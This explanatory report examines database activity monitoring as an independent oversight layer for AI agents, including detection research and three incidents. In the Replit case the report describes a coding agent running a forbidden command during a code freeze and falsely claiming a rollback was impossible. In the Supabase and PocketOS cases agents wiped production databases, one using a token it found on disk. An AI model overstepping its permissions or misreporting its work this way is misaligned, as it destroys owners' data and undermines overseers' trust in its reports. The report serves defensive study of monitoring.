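# Database activity monitoring as an oversight layer for AI agents

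## What database activity monitoring records, and why it might suit AI agents

Database activity monitoring (DAM) tools continuously record and analyse the statements that reach a database, including who sent each one, when and from where. They raise an alert when something looks wrong, and in some set-ups they stop a statement before it runs. Companies bought these tools to watch people, such as administrators with too much access, curious employees and intruders with stolen passwords. AI agents now send statements to the same databases. An AI agent here means a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, including databases, with little or no human approval of each step.

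Regulation did much to make DAM common. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes public companies accountable for their financial records, the payment card industry's security standard (PCI DSS) requires firms to log access to card data, and the US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to do something similar for patient data. In a note for the research firm Gartner, *Ten Database Activities Enterprises Need to Monitor*, Wheatman (2010) gave auditors warning signs to look for, such as an administrator reading the payroll, a login at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, or a call-centre worker who normally opens about 50 customer records a day suddenly opening thousands. These signs are based on a person with a role and a working day. An agent has no working day, and somebody may have asked it to open thousands of records.

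### One statement, and four places to catch it

A relational database keeps its data in tables. In PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a popular open-source database, a table is a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A SQL statement, or query, is one command to such a database. This one reads:

```
SELECT * FROM weather;
```

It returns every row and column of a table called "weather", and what comes back is the result set. This one deletes:

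```
DELETE FROM weather WHERE city = 'Hayward';
```

The command deletes the rows for one city. Without its WHERE condition, it would delete every row in the table, and PostgreSQL's *Deletions* warns that the system will not ask for confirmation first.

Many agents reach a database through an intermediary program. A common kind is a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface through which agents find and call outside tools. *MAP* (2026) found 272 servers for SQL databases among 10,862 MCP servers in two public collections. Oracle's *Monitoring the SQLcl MCP Server* includes the log of one short session. In it, the model Claude Sonnet 4 connects to a database called HR, reads everything in the "employees" table, asks for a description of that table and disconnects.

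The second of those steps has several parts. The model writes a tool call with the SQL inside it. The MCP server sends the SQL over a database connection, often under a service account, a login that a program uses and that many users or agents may share. The statement crosses the network, perhaps through a proxy, to the machine that hosts the database. The database checks permissions, runs the statement and returns the result set, which the model reads.

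The database's own audit log sits at the far end of this path, and it is the most exact of the four capture points. pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging*, the guide to an auditing extension, has a nice example of why that matters. A user sends a block of code that glues the strings "import" and "ant_table" together and creates a table under the combined name. PostgreSQL's ordinary log keeps the code as the user sent it, so a search for "important_table" finds nothing. pgAudit adds a line for the statement that actually ran, with the full table name in it. For the Hayward deletion, with per-table logging switched on, the main part of an entry would look roughly like this:

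```
2026-12-01 03:12:44 agent_svc weatherdb [4127]: AUDIT: SESSION,7,1,
WRITE,DELETE,TABLE,public.weather,DELETE FROM weather WHERE city = 'Hayward'
```

A pgAudit log entry can record the time, login, database, process number, type of statement, table and statement text. pgAudit logs nothing until an administrator chooses which classes of statement to log, and it omits parameter values and row counts unless someone turns them on. It does not keep the rows that a query returned. It also cannot reliably audit superusers, the logins with unrestricted rights, which is a problem if an agent has one.

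Audit logging adds load to the database. pgAudit's guide warns that log files can grow to many times the size of the data inserted, and that delays can be noticeable. The overhead was higher in older systems. Securosis' *Database Activity Monitoring & Event Collection Options* (2008), a post by an analyst firm, put early overhead at upwards of 50% on some platforms and said that careless settings could still push it past 15%. Customers of Amazon's Aurora database can choose between two modes. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Aurora with Database Activity Streams* explains that a session in synchronous mode waits until its record is saved, while a session in asynchronous mode continues and the record follows. AWS acknowledges on its database blog that asynchronous mode may skip a few records under heavy load. If a record cannot be saved in synchronous mode, the session still continues, and Aurora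 sends a notice of the gap.

Monitoring a copy of the network traffic adds no load to the database. A switch or tap duplicates the packets, and a separate machine extracts the SQL, the parameters, the status code and the returned data (which most products then discarded to save disk space, according to Securosis). But this method misses commands typed at the server's own console and jobs that the database starts itself, because neither crosses the network. If the copying device drops a packet, there is no record that anything was missed. Encryption was a minor worry in 2008 but is a major one now, and *Database Activity Monitoring*, from the security vendor Cyral, describes unencrypted database connections as rare.

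Software on the host machine closes most of these gaps. Lane (2012), in *Understanding and Selecting DSP*, considered it a basic requirement because it captures console activity and statements that arrive over encrypted connections. Oracle's version, described in *Using the Host Monitor Agent*, reads traffic from the machine's network card. An older guide, Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution*, put the performance overhead of leading products at no more than 3–5%. A more serious limit, which Cyral notes, is that customers cannot install the software on a database that a provider runs for them as a service.

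A proxy sits between clients and the database and forwards only the statements it allows. Oracle recommends that the database reject connections from anywhere else, since a client that can connect directly bypasses the proxy. Because statements arrive through the proxy, the database identifies the proxy as the client, whoever sent them. *MAP* points out that when several MCP servers share a login, a proxy can inspect the SQL but generally cannot tell which local process issued it. The proxy is also one more machine that has to stay up.

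Oracle (2026), describing its own product Audit Vault and Database Firewall, recommends combining audit logs with network capture. Network capture alone misses what a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) does after someone calls it, and auditing every operation is impractical. None of the four points covers the management interface, the hosting provider's controls for creating, copying or deleting whole databases without SQL. This gap is relevant to the cases in which coding agents have deleted production databases.

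### Recording, alerting and blocking

Recording has no immediate effect, but it lets somebody work out afterwards what happened and perhaps repair it. An alert also calls for a person's attention. Oracle gives the example of an alert for more than ten failed logins from one address within a minute. Blocking stops a statement before it runs.

A monitor's position on the path to the database affects what it can do. In Oracle's product, the host software and the monitor that reads a copy of network traffic can record and alert, but only the proxy can block. Lane describes host software from other makers that can drop a query or reset the user's connection. Oracle's proxy applies its rules in stages. It first checks the connection's network address, operating-system user, program and database account, then the structure of the SQL, and then the tables and the type of operation. A default rule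 passes, logs or blocks anything the earlier rules don't cover. The proxy can also replace a forbidden statement with a different one.

How much blocking matters depends on the harm. If an agent runs a DELETE without a condition, the table is already empty by the time a person sees the alert, but for a theft that takes a week, an alert on the first day may be enough. The main argument against blocking is false alarms, because a mistaken block breaks a task that was going fine, while a mistaken alert wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Delay is a smaller concern. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them.

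### How a tool decides what is suspicious

Recording is the easy part, and a record only becomes an alert once some method picks out the suspect statements.

Query auditing checks whether the answers given so far have revealed protected information, or whether the next answer would. For example, two average salaries that are harmless separately can reveal one person's salary if the two groups differ only by that person.

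Anomaly detection builds a profile, a statistical description of a user's or role's normal queries, and flags departures from it. *Database Anomalous Activities*, by Costante, Vavilis and colleagues, divides the data used to build such profiles into the text of the query, its context (who sent it, when, from where) and the result set. Its example is a doctor who usually reads 20 patient records a day and one day reads 500. The query may be valid for a doctor, and only the amount of data reveals the anomaly.

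Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive content, such as card numbers, and stop or report attempts to move it where it should not go. They often work on e-mail, laptops and network traffic. Costante and colleagues treat database activity monitoring (DAM) as the form of DLP that acts earliest, when the data leaves the database.

Three measures apply to all of these. The detection rate is the share of harmful queries that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that point to something harmful, and it depends on the other two and on how rare harm is. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *h* the share of all queries that are harmful, then

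precision = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose a database receives 100,000 queries a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision is still only about 8%. Costante and colleagues made the same point when they called a 5% false positive rate unacceptable in a system with thousands of transactions a minute.

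Agents could make this worse. In *Insights FAQs from speaking to folks re our MCP Server* (2025), the Oracle product manager who blogs as thatjeffsmith describes how a model working with a badly documented database guesses which table it needs, reads ten rows to check, and looks up the table's description. A new employee or an intruder would do the same.

### A record that the model does not write

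The attraction of DAM for agents is that the record comes from outside the model. Written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do, may be incomplete or misleading, and a model's summary of its own work may be wrong. The audit log does not depend on either. If a DELETE statement ran, a properly configured database logs a DELETE statement, whatever the model wrote beforehand. That makes DAM an action-level monitor, a check that judges an agent by what it does. (Whether such a monitor gives up much by ignoring the reasoning is something researchers have tested directly.)

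A small experiment in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), covering nine round trips, shows this independence. An earlier version of the system relied on the agent to declare which data it had used. In the experiment, a SQL parser between the agent and the database extracted every table and column from the query, so the agent no longer reported its own data use and could not underreport it. Views and stored procedures remain difficult because the text of a query need not name the tables underneath them.

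Not every field in a log has this property, though. In Oracle's sample session, the model wrote a comment in the SQL that gives its own name. According to thatjeffsmith, the server instructs the agent to identify itself, and some agents misunderstand and give the wrong name. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that a single row can contain both a claim by the model and a fact about what ran.

Independence also requires that the agent cannot alter the record afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues for tamper-resistant logs because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Nian and colleagues rank the protections, with a log that only allows additions as the weakest. A stronger one is a chain that ties each entry to the one before with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that a later edit breaks the links. A digital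 signature is stronger still, because an outsider can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. An ordinary table that anyone with the right login can edit has none of these protections. Aurora relies more on separating roles. Database administrators have no access to its activity stream, so an agent with an administrator's login would have none either.

The record doesn't include the agent's task or purpose. An agent that reads the whole "employees" table could be preparing a headcount report or stealing the data. Nian and colleagues list five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. An auditor can answer the first and last from a well-kept database log. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from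 the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, an auditor can't use the log to check the rule "Open a customer's file only if that customer has an open request" unless the requests are logged too.

One could ask the agent for its purpose. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) proposes that agents attach a "brief" to their queries, a plain-language statement of their goals and the stage they have reached. This seems sensible for efficiency, the proposal's aim, because the database could skip work the agent does not need. For oversight, the brief lacks the independence that made the log attractive, because the model writes it. A purpose taken from the user's original request would be better evidence, provided that something other than the model carries it to the database. The US standards agency NIST has not settled how to record intent either.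 *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a planned NIST project, asks for comments on how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an action back to a human authorisation. DAM logs actions independently of the agent but offers no comparable record of intent.

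### The advocates' case

Varonis, which sells DAM, makes the fullest argument for using it on agents in *Why AI Agents Are Making Database Activity Monitoring Critical Again* (2026). The article starts from the premise that the database is the last point before an action takes effect, and the only place to observe what ran, what data it touched and what remained changed afterwards. It gives the hypothetical example of a developer who asks an agent to change a database's structure for a new feature. The request is narrow and legitimate, but while carrying it out the agent alters tables that other applications share, drops an index to speed up the job, and creates new roles and permissions that outlast the task and could serve as back doors. A filter that reads the prompt would have trouble predicting any of this, because the harm depends on the state of the database, but the DAM log would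 contain every statement the agent ran.

Oracle, also a vendor, is making a similar pitch. Gayton (2026) reports in *Oracle puts database security controls beneath AI agents* that the company is placing its controls beneath the agents so that protection is consistent.

Varonis acknowledges the limits of the older product. When a human administrator ran an odd statement, an investigator could ask them why or look up the change request. An agent's statement may involve a user, an application, an MCP server and a shared database role, but the log records only the role. Varonis also argues that DAM worked on people largely as a deterrent, because they knew someone was watching and could lose their jobs, whereas an agent cannot be fired. The company therefore wants real controls instead of passive surveillance, and a second product upstream that passes the user's identity and the purpose of the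 request to the monitor. Varonis sells this combination, and its article supports it with the imagined migration and no measurements.

The argument for keeping the record follows from where the database sits, so it holds regardless of who is selling the monitoring. The separate claim that someone can pick out the harmful statements in that record, with a tolerable rate of false alarms, needs evidence from real query logs. In its documentation, which is more cautious than its marketing, Oracle advises customers to audit a model's queries regularly and not to give the model direct access to a production database.

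## Three production databases deleted by coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands for a developer. Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents deleted three production databases whose owners publicly described the loss. A production database holds the real data of a live service, and developers usually keep a separate development or staging copy for experiments. Nobody had asked the agents to delete anything. In the Replit and Supabase cases, the agents did the damage through SQL, which a database monitor can record. At PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, the agent used the hosting provider's management interface and sent no SQL.

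### Replit: an empty database and a doubtful confession

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service where an agent builds software from users' descriptions. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, and the agent had standing instructions in a file to show every proposed change and wait for permission. Neither was technically enforced. The agent had direct access to the database, and Replit then used a single database for previews, tests and live data, as heise reported in *Artificial intelligence*.

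Lemkin discovered the loss at his next session. The agent told him the database appeared empty and something had cleared it since his last login. Later it wrote, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". The command seems to have called Drizzle, a tool that changes a database's tables to match the definitions in a project's code. Such commands can delete data that no longer fits those definitions.

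The agent's confession doesn't fully explain the deletion. In the longer version that 80 Level quotes, the agent says it ran db:push because the database already looked empty, and that Drizzle's output had been "No changes detected". If both are true, something else emptied the tables before db:push ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and, in a post that NDTV reproduces, promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. The agent was clearly responsible, but it is unclear which SQL statement deleted the data. A database audit log would have shown in a line or two whether it was a DROP TABLE (which removes a table), a TRUNCATE (which empties one) or a DELETE, along with the time and the login.

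Without such a log, investigators have to work out what happened from the damage. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another incident, in which every group of tables that the tool Prisma managed was empty while a neighbouring group was intact. The investigators inferred from this pattern that a Prisma command had emptied the tables, then searched the project's files for what had let the command reach production.

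Replit's agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post, in which he said the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery, but Lemkin's post is the better evidence. Lemkin told his followers that the app was only a demo, though the data was real, and that he had lost around 100 hours of work. A statement log would not have exposed the agent's error because it contains no information about backups.

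An alert would have reached Lemkin before his next session, though probably after the tables were empty. A rule blocking DROP, TRUNCATE and unconditional DELETE would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped much ordinary development, because development and production shared a database. An agent building an app creates and drops tables all day, and in a shared database the statement that removes a test table looks just like the one that removes a customer table. Development and production needed separate databases before such a rule could be useful.

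Within days Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development from production, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. *Development and production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, describes further protections. The agent now reads production through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. Changes to table structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of the database and waits for approval. PGAIBench, covered later, tests this kind of rehearsal.

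This separation in effect blocks every write the agent sends to production, so no detector has to judge which writes are suspicious. It also causes no false alarms, because the agent no longer has a legitimate reason to write there. A person can still approve a change that loses data. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in it. The separation also applies only to databases that Replit manages, so developers who connect an agent to a database elsewhere have to set the limits themselves.

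### Supabase: a comparison that erased 22 tables

The developer in the July 2026 case set almost no limits on the agent. The fullest account is *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post. The production database, a PostgreSQL database hosted on Supabase, belonged to a personal website with reviews and comparisons of tools. While reworking the comparison pages, the developer connected Claude Opus 5, in a mode called Ultracode, directly to this database. The agent had permission to study the code, run commands and fix problems in both the content and the schema (the structure of the tables).

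The project used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of SQL commands that run in order. The agent ran a command of this form:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <production database>
```

The command compares two versions of a schema. To work out the schema that the migrations produce, Prisma replays them in a shadow database, a separate database used only for this purpose. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but hosting providers often forbid this, so the developer has to supply the address of an existing one. Here the agent supplied the address of the production database.

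Prisma therefore wiped production and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted nearly 130 tool entries and 21 comparison set-ups, along with users, reviews and likes. Two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, were lost entirely because the old migrations did not define them.

Reports often say that the agent did the damage in ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to 28 July and includes the developer's post. In that post, the ten minutes start when the developer first tried the tool, so the wipe itself must have been shorter. The agent then stopped, wrote that it had to check for damage, and told the developer that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame. Unlike Replit's agent, it gave a correct report without being asked. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content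 from backups and other sources.

This incident is a good argument for monitoring at the database. The shell command contains the harmless word "diff", so a monitor that read only the agent's commands could easily have let it through. The database received a series of statements that removed tables and created new ones. An audit log would have recorded those statements whatever the command was called, provided that logging of structural changes was switched on.

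An alert on the first dropped table would probably have come too late, because a person would have had to read it and cut the connection before the program sending the statements finished. A proxy that blocked DROP TABLE statements could have stopped the run near its start. That rule would have interfered little with the agent's work, because repairing a schema mostly means altering tables. It would not have been complete protection, since an ALTER statement can also remove a column and its data. A read-only login would have been the simplest block, but it would also have prevented the agent from making the repairs it was there for.

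People make the same mistake without an agent. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post by azarapersi on the support forum of Railway, another hosting company, describes running the same Prisma command with the production address in the wrong place and losing every table in a database with 66 applied migrations. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026) reports another case on the same forum, from May. A rule against dropping production tables would have helped in all three cases, regardless of whether a person or a model ran the command.

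Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human consents. Prisma (2026) announced on 17 July that this check now also covered `db push`, another risky command. Eleven days later, an agent wiped the database with `migrate diff`. A list of dangerous commands protects only against the commands on it, and it is easy to leave off one that wipes a database as a side effect of comparing two schemas.

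Madden argues that warnings fail with agents because the error message often includes the flag that overrides the protection, and the agent uses it. He cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables. Prisma 8, which he is promoting, has no reset command and no shadow database. It compares two recorded versions of the schema without connecting to any database, and it can reject a DELETE that lacks a WHERE condition before the statement runs. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the production password from opening its own connection and running any command. Blocks inside the developer's toolkit have this weakness, as do proxies if the database accepts connections that bypass them. SQL firewalls built into the database, discussed later with Oracle's and Microsoft's products, do not.

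### PocketOS: nine seconds and no SQL

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder gives his version in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage beneath a database, at Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task, and sent Railway's API (the interface that programs use to control the service) this request:

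```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Nine seconds, by Crane's count, was enough to delete the production database and the backups attached to it.

Retellings have changed the details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key, used it to reach the database and then tracked down the backups in a separate step. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as a product of Anthropic, which made only the model. Railway's statement is the best check on Crane's account because the two openly disputed who was to blame. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same request that Crane does. The credential was a Railway API token, the interface was Railway's own, and one call removed both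 the database and access to its backups.

The error matters when choosing a safeguard. Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells security for machine identities, and explains how the company's product would have flagged the Amazon key or kept the deletion from reaching Amazon. There was no such key, and no request went to Amazon. The idea of checking an action before it takes effect still applies, but the check would have had to be at Railway.

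The two sides disagree about the token's permissions. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, so each was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process steered people towards the broadest kind. Either way, a token created to manage domains could destroy a production database, and the agent could read that token from disk.

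DAM would have recorded no deletion in the PocketOS case, because the database received no statement to delete anything. The monitor would have detected failed connections when the storage disappeared, as it would in an ordinary crash. If the audit log was on the same volume, it would have been lost too. A SQL firewall would not have prevented the deletion, even with a perfect list of forbidden statements. Madden mentions another agent that deleted a hosted Amazon database server and its snapshots, which is also an operation on the server rather than a SQL command.

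The corresponding monitor would watch calls to the hosting provider. The request above identifies the volume but doesn't show that it belongs to production, so a reviewer would have to look that up. Deleting a volume can also be legitimate, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API treated the call just as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script. A useful rule would have to combine the operation with the environment and perhaps with the token's usual activity, since this token had only ever been used to change domains before it was used to delete storage.

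Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose a delay instead. It already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot go rogue there. That claim is too strong, because the server does not restrain an agent that can reach the API another way. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk and called the API directly.

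PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the data, about two days after the loss according to Mallett. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

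### How much time an alert leaves

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast by the standards of most security teams, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. Even with an automatic alert, someone with the authority to cancel the operation would have had to read the alert, understand it and act within those nine seconds. Railway's API at that time also provided no way to cancel the deletion.

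A company can prevent a deletion this fast only by blocking it before it runs or by removing the agent's ability to request it. In its review of the Replit incident, SaaStr asks for real-time monitoring to flag destructive behaviour before it causes damage. To prevent a deletion, that monitoring must also be able to stop the statement from running.

Alerts can still limit further damage. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse while trying to fix it, so a quick alert gives someone the chance to end the session. A log with exact times also helps with recovery. Some databases offer point-in-time restore, which returns the data to its state at a chosen moment, and the best moment is just before the first destructive statement. At Replit, the log could have supplied that time even though the agent's account was confused.

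Delayed deletion protects data more than a faster alert could. Railway's 48-hour window means that all the data can still be recovered even if an alert arrives the next morning. Replit similarly keeps a removed production database for seven days. These windows cover only the deletion of whole volumes and databases. Recovery from a DROP or DELETE that runs inside a working database depends on backups. A monitor that can block SQL statements is therefore most useful against these commands, while the provider's safeguards are strongest for the volume and database deletions that a SQL monitor can't detect.

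### How common is this?

Three well-documented incidents show how the damage happens, but not how often. The most prominent attempt at a count is Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Cyera's researchers reviewed more than 7,200 public reports of AI security and operational incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, and accepted 344 as verified cases of damage by agents in settings relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker.

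Cyera sells data loss prevention and a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits from a large number, and it did the verification itself. The 188 cases also cover harm to organisations in general, not just deleted databases. Public reports are a skewed sample too, because a dramatic loss with a confession spreads widely, while a company that quietly restores a backup may tell nobody. These problems bias the count in different directions, so the true total could be well above or below Cyera's.

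Even a better count of incidents would not give the rate of harm. Cyera collected cases of damage but did not compare them with the number of agent sessions that ended without any. The share of agents' queries that are harmful, *h* in the precision formula, is therefore unknown, and so is the number of false alarms a monitor would raise for each real one.

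## Query profiles tested on a company's own database logs

A rule against DROP TABLE works because hardly anyone has a good reason to drop a production table. A rule against theft is much harder to write, since a thief reads data with the same SELECT statements as everyone else. Anomaly detection instead compares each query with a profile of the user's past queries. Two research groups have tested such profiles on real query logs, in enough detail to estimate how many false alarms the profiles might cause among agents' queries.

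### Guessing who sent a query

Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Access Patterns in Relational Databases*, reduce each query in the audit log to five fields: the command, the tables and columns in the output, and the tables and columns in the WHERE condition. Their example involves two tables, R1 and R2, with four columns each:

```
SELECT R1.A1, R1.C1, R2.B2, R2.D2
FROM R1, R2
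WHERE R1.B1 = R2.B2;
```

The coarsest version of the method keeps only the command and the number of tables and columns. It records this query as a SELECT with two tables and four columns in the output, and two tables and two columns in the condition. A middle version counts the columns of each table separately. The finest version records which columns appear, so [1, 0, 1, 0] means that the output includes the first and third columns of R1. All three versions ignore the values in the condition, so a search for one customer looks the same as a search for another.

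The method builds a profile for each role (the permissions a company gives everyone in the same job) because individuals are hard to profile. According to Kamra and colleagues, a very active user's profile fits past habits too closely and causes false alarms, while the profile of someone who seldom sends a query is too general and misses real problems.

A naive Bayes classifier then predicts which role sent each new query. For a query with features *a*₁ to *aₙ*, it calculates a score for every role *r*:

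score(*r*) = *p*(*r*) × *p*(*a*₁ | *r*) × … × *p*(*aₙ* | *r*)

Here *p*(*r*) is the share of past queries that came from role *r*, and each *p*(*aᵢ* | *r*) is the share of that role's queries that had feature *aᵢ*. The system predicts the role with the highest score and raises an alarm if the query came from a login with a different role.

Suppose payroll staff send 20% of queries and support staff send the other 80%, and that 90% of payroll queries but only 1% of support queries read the salary column. On that feature alone, a query that reads the salary column scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for payroll and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for support. The classifier therefore predicts payroll, and it raises an alarm if the query came from a support login.

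The word "naive" refers to the assumption that the features are independent of each other within a role. This is untrue of SQL, where certain tables and columns tend to appear together, but it lets the program estimate every probability by counting. A feature the role has never used would set the whole score to zero, so Kamra and colleagues add the equivalent of 100 average queries to each role's history.

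This design detects queries that look like another role's work. It would miss a payroll clerk who copies every salary to sell the list, because those queries look like normal payroll work.

Kamra and colleagues tested their method on 8,368 real queries that eight applications had sent to a Microsoft SQL Server database with 130 tables. The log contained no roles, so they treated each application as a role. They also had no real intrusions, so they simulated them by relabeling normal queries as coming from a different application. The classifier missed 2.4% to 2.6% of these, depending on the version. It also raised false alarms on 17.1% to 19.2% of the normal queries, which Kamra and colleagues call a "matter of concern". They suspect that the particular dataset or the large number of features caused the high false alarm rate.

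The proposed system wrongly flagged more than one harmless query in six. It is designed to check each query before it runs and can drop the query or disconnect the user, but at this error rate automatic blocking would severely disrupt the applications. The test queries also came from ordinary programs, which usually reuse a fixed set of queries with new values. An agent that writes new SQL for every task should be harder to profile.

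Swapping the labels tests whether the classifier can recognise who sent a query, not whether it can recognise harm. Kamra and colleagues encountered this difference in a second experiment, which used synthetic data without roles. They grouped similar queries into clusters and flagged any query unusually far from the centre of its user's cluster. The results were poor, probably because the relabelled queries came from the same overall distribution as the normal ones and so were not outliers. The method did better when the intruder's queries came from a different distribution and normal users had narrow habits. An agent that does damage with the kind of query it routinely sends would be difficult to detect this way.

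### Histograms and two million transactions

*Hunting the Unknown* (Costante, den Hartog and colleagues, 2014) describes a simpler approach with no classifier. The system builds a set of histograms for each user, one per feature, with features such as the commands the user sends, the columns the user reads, the time of day and the network address. Each bar shows the share of the user's past queries with that value. The system flags a new query as anomalous if any of its values falls in a bar at or below a set threshold. In the tests the threshold was zero, so an alarm meant that the query contained a value that had not appeared in that user's past queries.

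Every alarm therefore comes with a reason. In one example, a user, Sally, sends a query at 2:24 a.m. that reads the columns "disease" and "nationality", and the security officer sees these values next to her usual ones. If Sally is entitled to read the "disease" column, the officer marks that cause as a false positive. The system then adds the column to her profile and deletes any other waiting alarm with the same cause.

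The main test used a log of 2,349,198 transactions from an operational database with about 100 users at a large IT company. The researchers built the profiles from about 70% of the transactions and kept the other 704,761 for testing. The database's security administrator then logged in as one of the profiled users and ran 107 harmful queries, such as lookups of other employees' passwords.

The histogram profiles caught all 107 and raised 11,596 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.65%. Costante and colleagues also rebuilt the three versions of Kamra's method and a similar method with extra context features. On the same data, these methods had false positive rates of 12% to 15%, or roughly 86,000 to 106,000 false alarms. The comparison slightly favours the histogram profiles because they used more features, although Costante and colleagues doubt that more features would have helped naive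 Bayes much.

The older methods also caught all 107 harmful queries, so the test can't show which method is better at detection. The test was probably easy, because the administrator's queries read information that normal employees don't usually access, and a system that looks for new behaviour should notice that. An agent with broad permissions may already have read the same sensitive columns many times for good reasons, so its harmful queries might not look new.

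A second test, on a simulated hospital database, showed that a false positive rate measured on one database may not hold on another. Kamra's method had a rate of 12% to 15% at the IT company but about 70% at the hospital when it predicted individual users. The histogram method's rate stayed close to 1%, but it missed all 26 queries in which a general practitioner read the records of patients with HIV. After the researchers added features of the returned data, which the next section covers, it caught 21 of them.

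### Seven corrections

At the IT company, seven corrections by the officer lowered the false positive rate from 1.65% to 0.05%. One correction removed 3,362 false alarms. After four, 327 remained, and after seven, 318. A few new but harmless habits had evidently caused thousands of alarms. At the simulated hospital, the false alarms had less in common, and seven corrections reduced them only from 100 to 92.

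The 0.05% figure is probably too optimistic, because Costante and colleagues made the corrections and then counted the remaining alarms on the same test data. A fairer test would apply the corrections to one month's queries and count the false alarms in the next month. New habits would presumably appear then, and each would need its own correction.

The researchers also assumed the log was free of attacks, so they counted every alarm on the company's normal traffic as false without checking whether an employee had been misusing the database. If the test part contained some misuse, the true false positive rate was a little lower than 1.65%. Misuse in the training part would be worse, because the system would have learned it as normal behaviour and would not have flagged it. The assumption also made the corrections easier than in practice, since marking an alarm as false was always the right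 answer.

A mistaken correction can hide later harm. Once the officer has approved the "disease" column for Sally, her use of it no longer raises an alarm, even if she later has no good reason to read it. Costante and colleagues report how the corrections affected false alarms, but not whether the corrected system still caught all 107 harmful queries.

The paper acknowledges two blind spots. The system checks each feature separately, so if Sally normally deletes values in the "age" column and reads the "disease" column, it won't flag her for deleting values in the "disease" column. It also checks one query at a time and can miss a theft spread over many queries, a problem that query auditing tries to address.

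### A million agent queries a day

Costante and colleagues borrow a figure from computer networks, where they say anomaly detection starts to become usable at a false positive rate of around 0.01%. Nobody has established this figure for databases, but the precision formula from the first section helps explain why the rate has to be so low.

Suppose a company's agents send one million queries a day, ten of them harmful, and the detector catches all ten. The last column below assumes that an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm.

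| False positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17.1% | Kamra and colleagues, best version | 171,000 | 0.006% | 14,250 |
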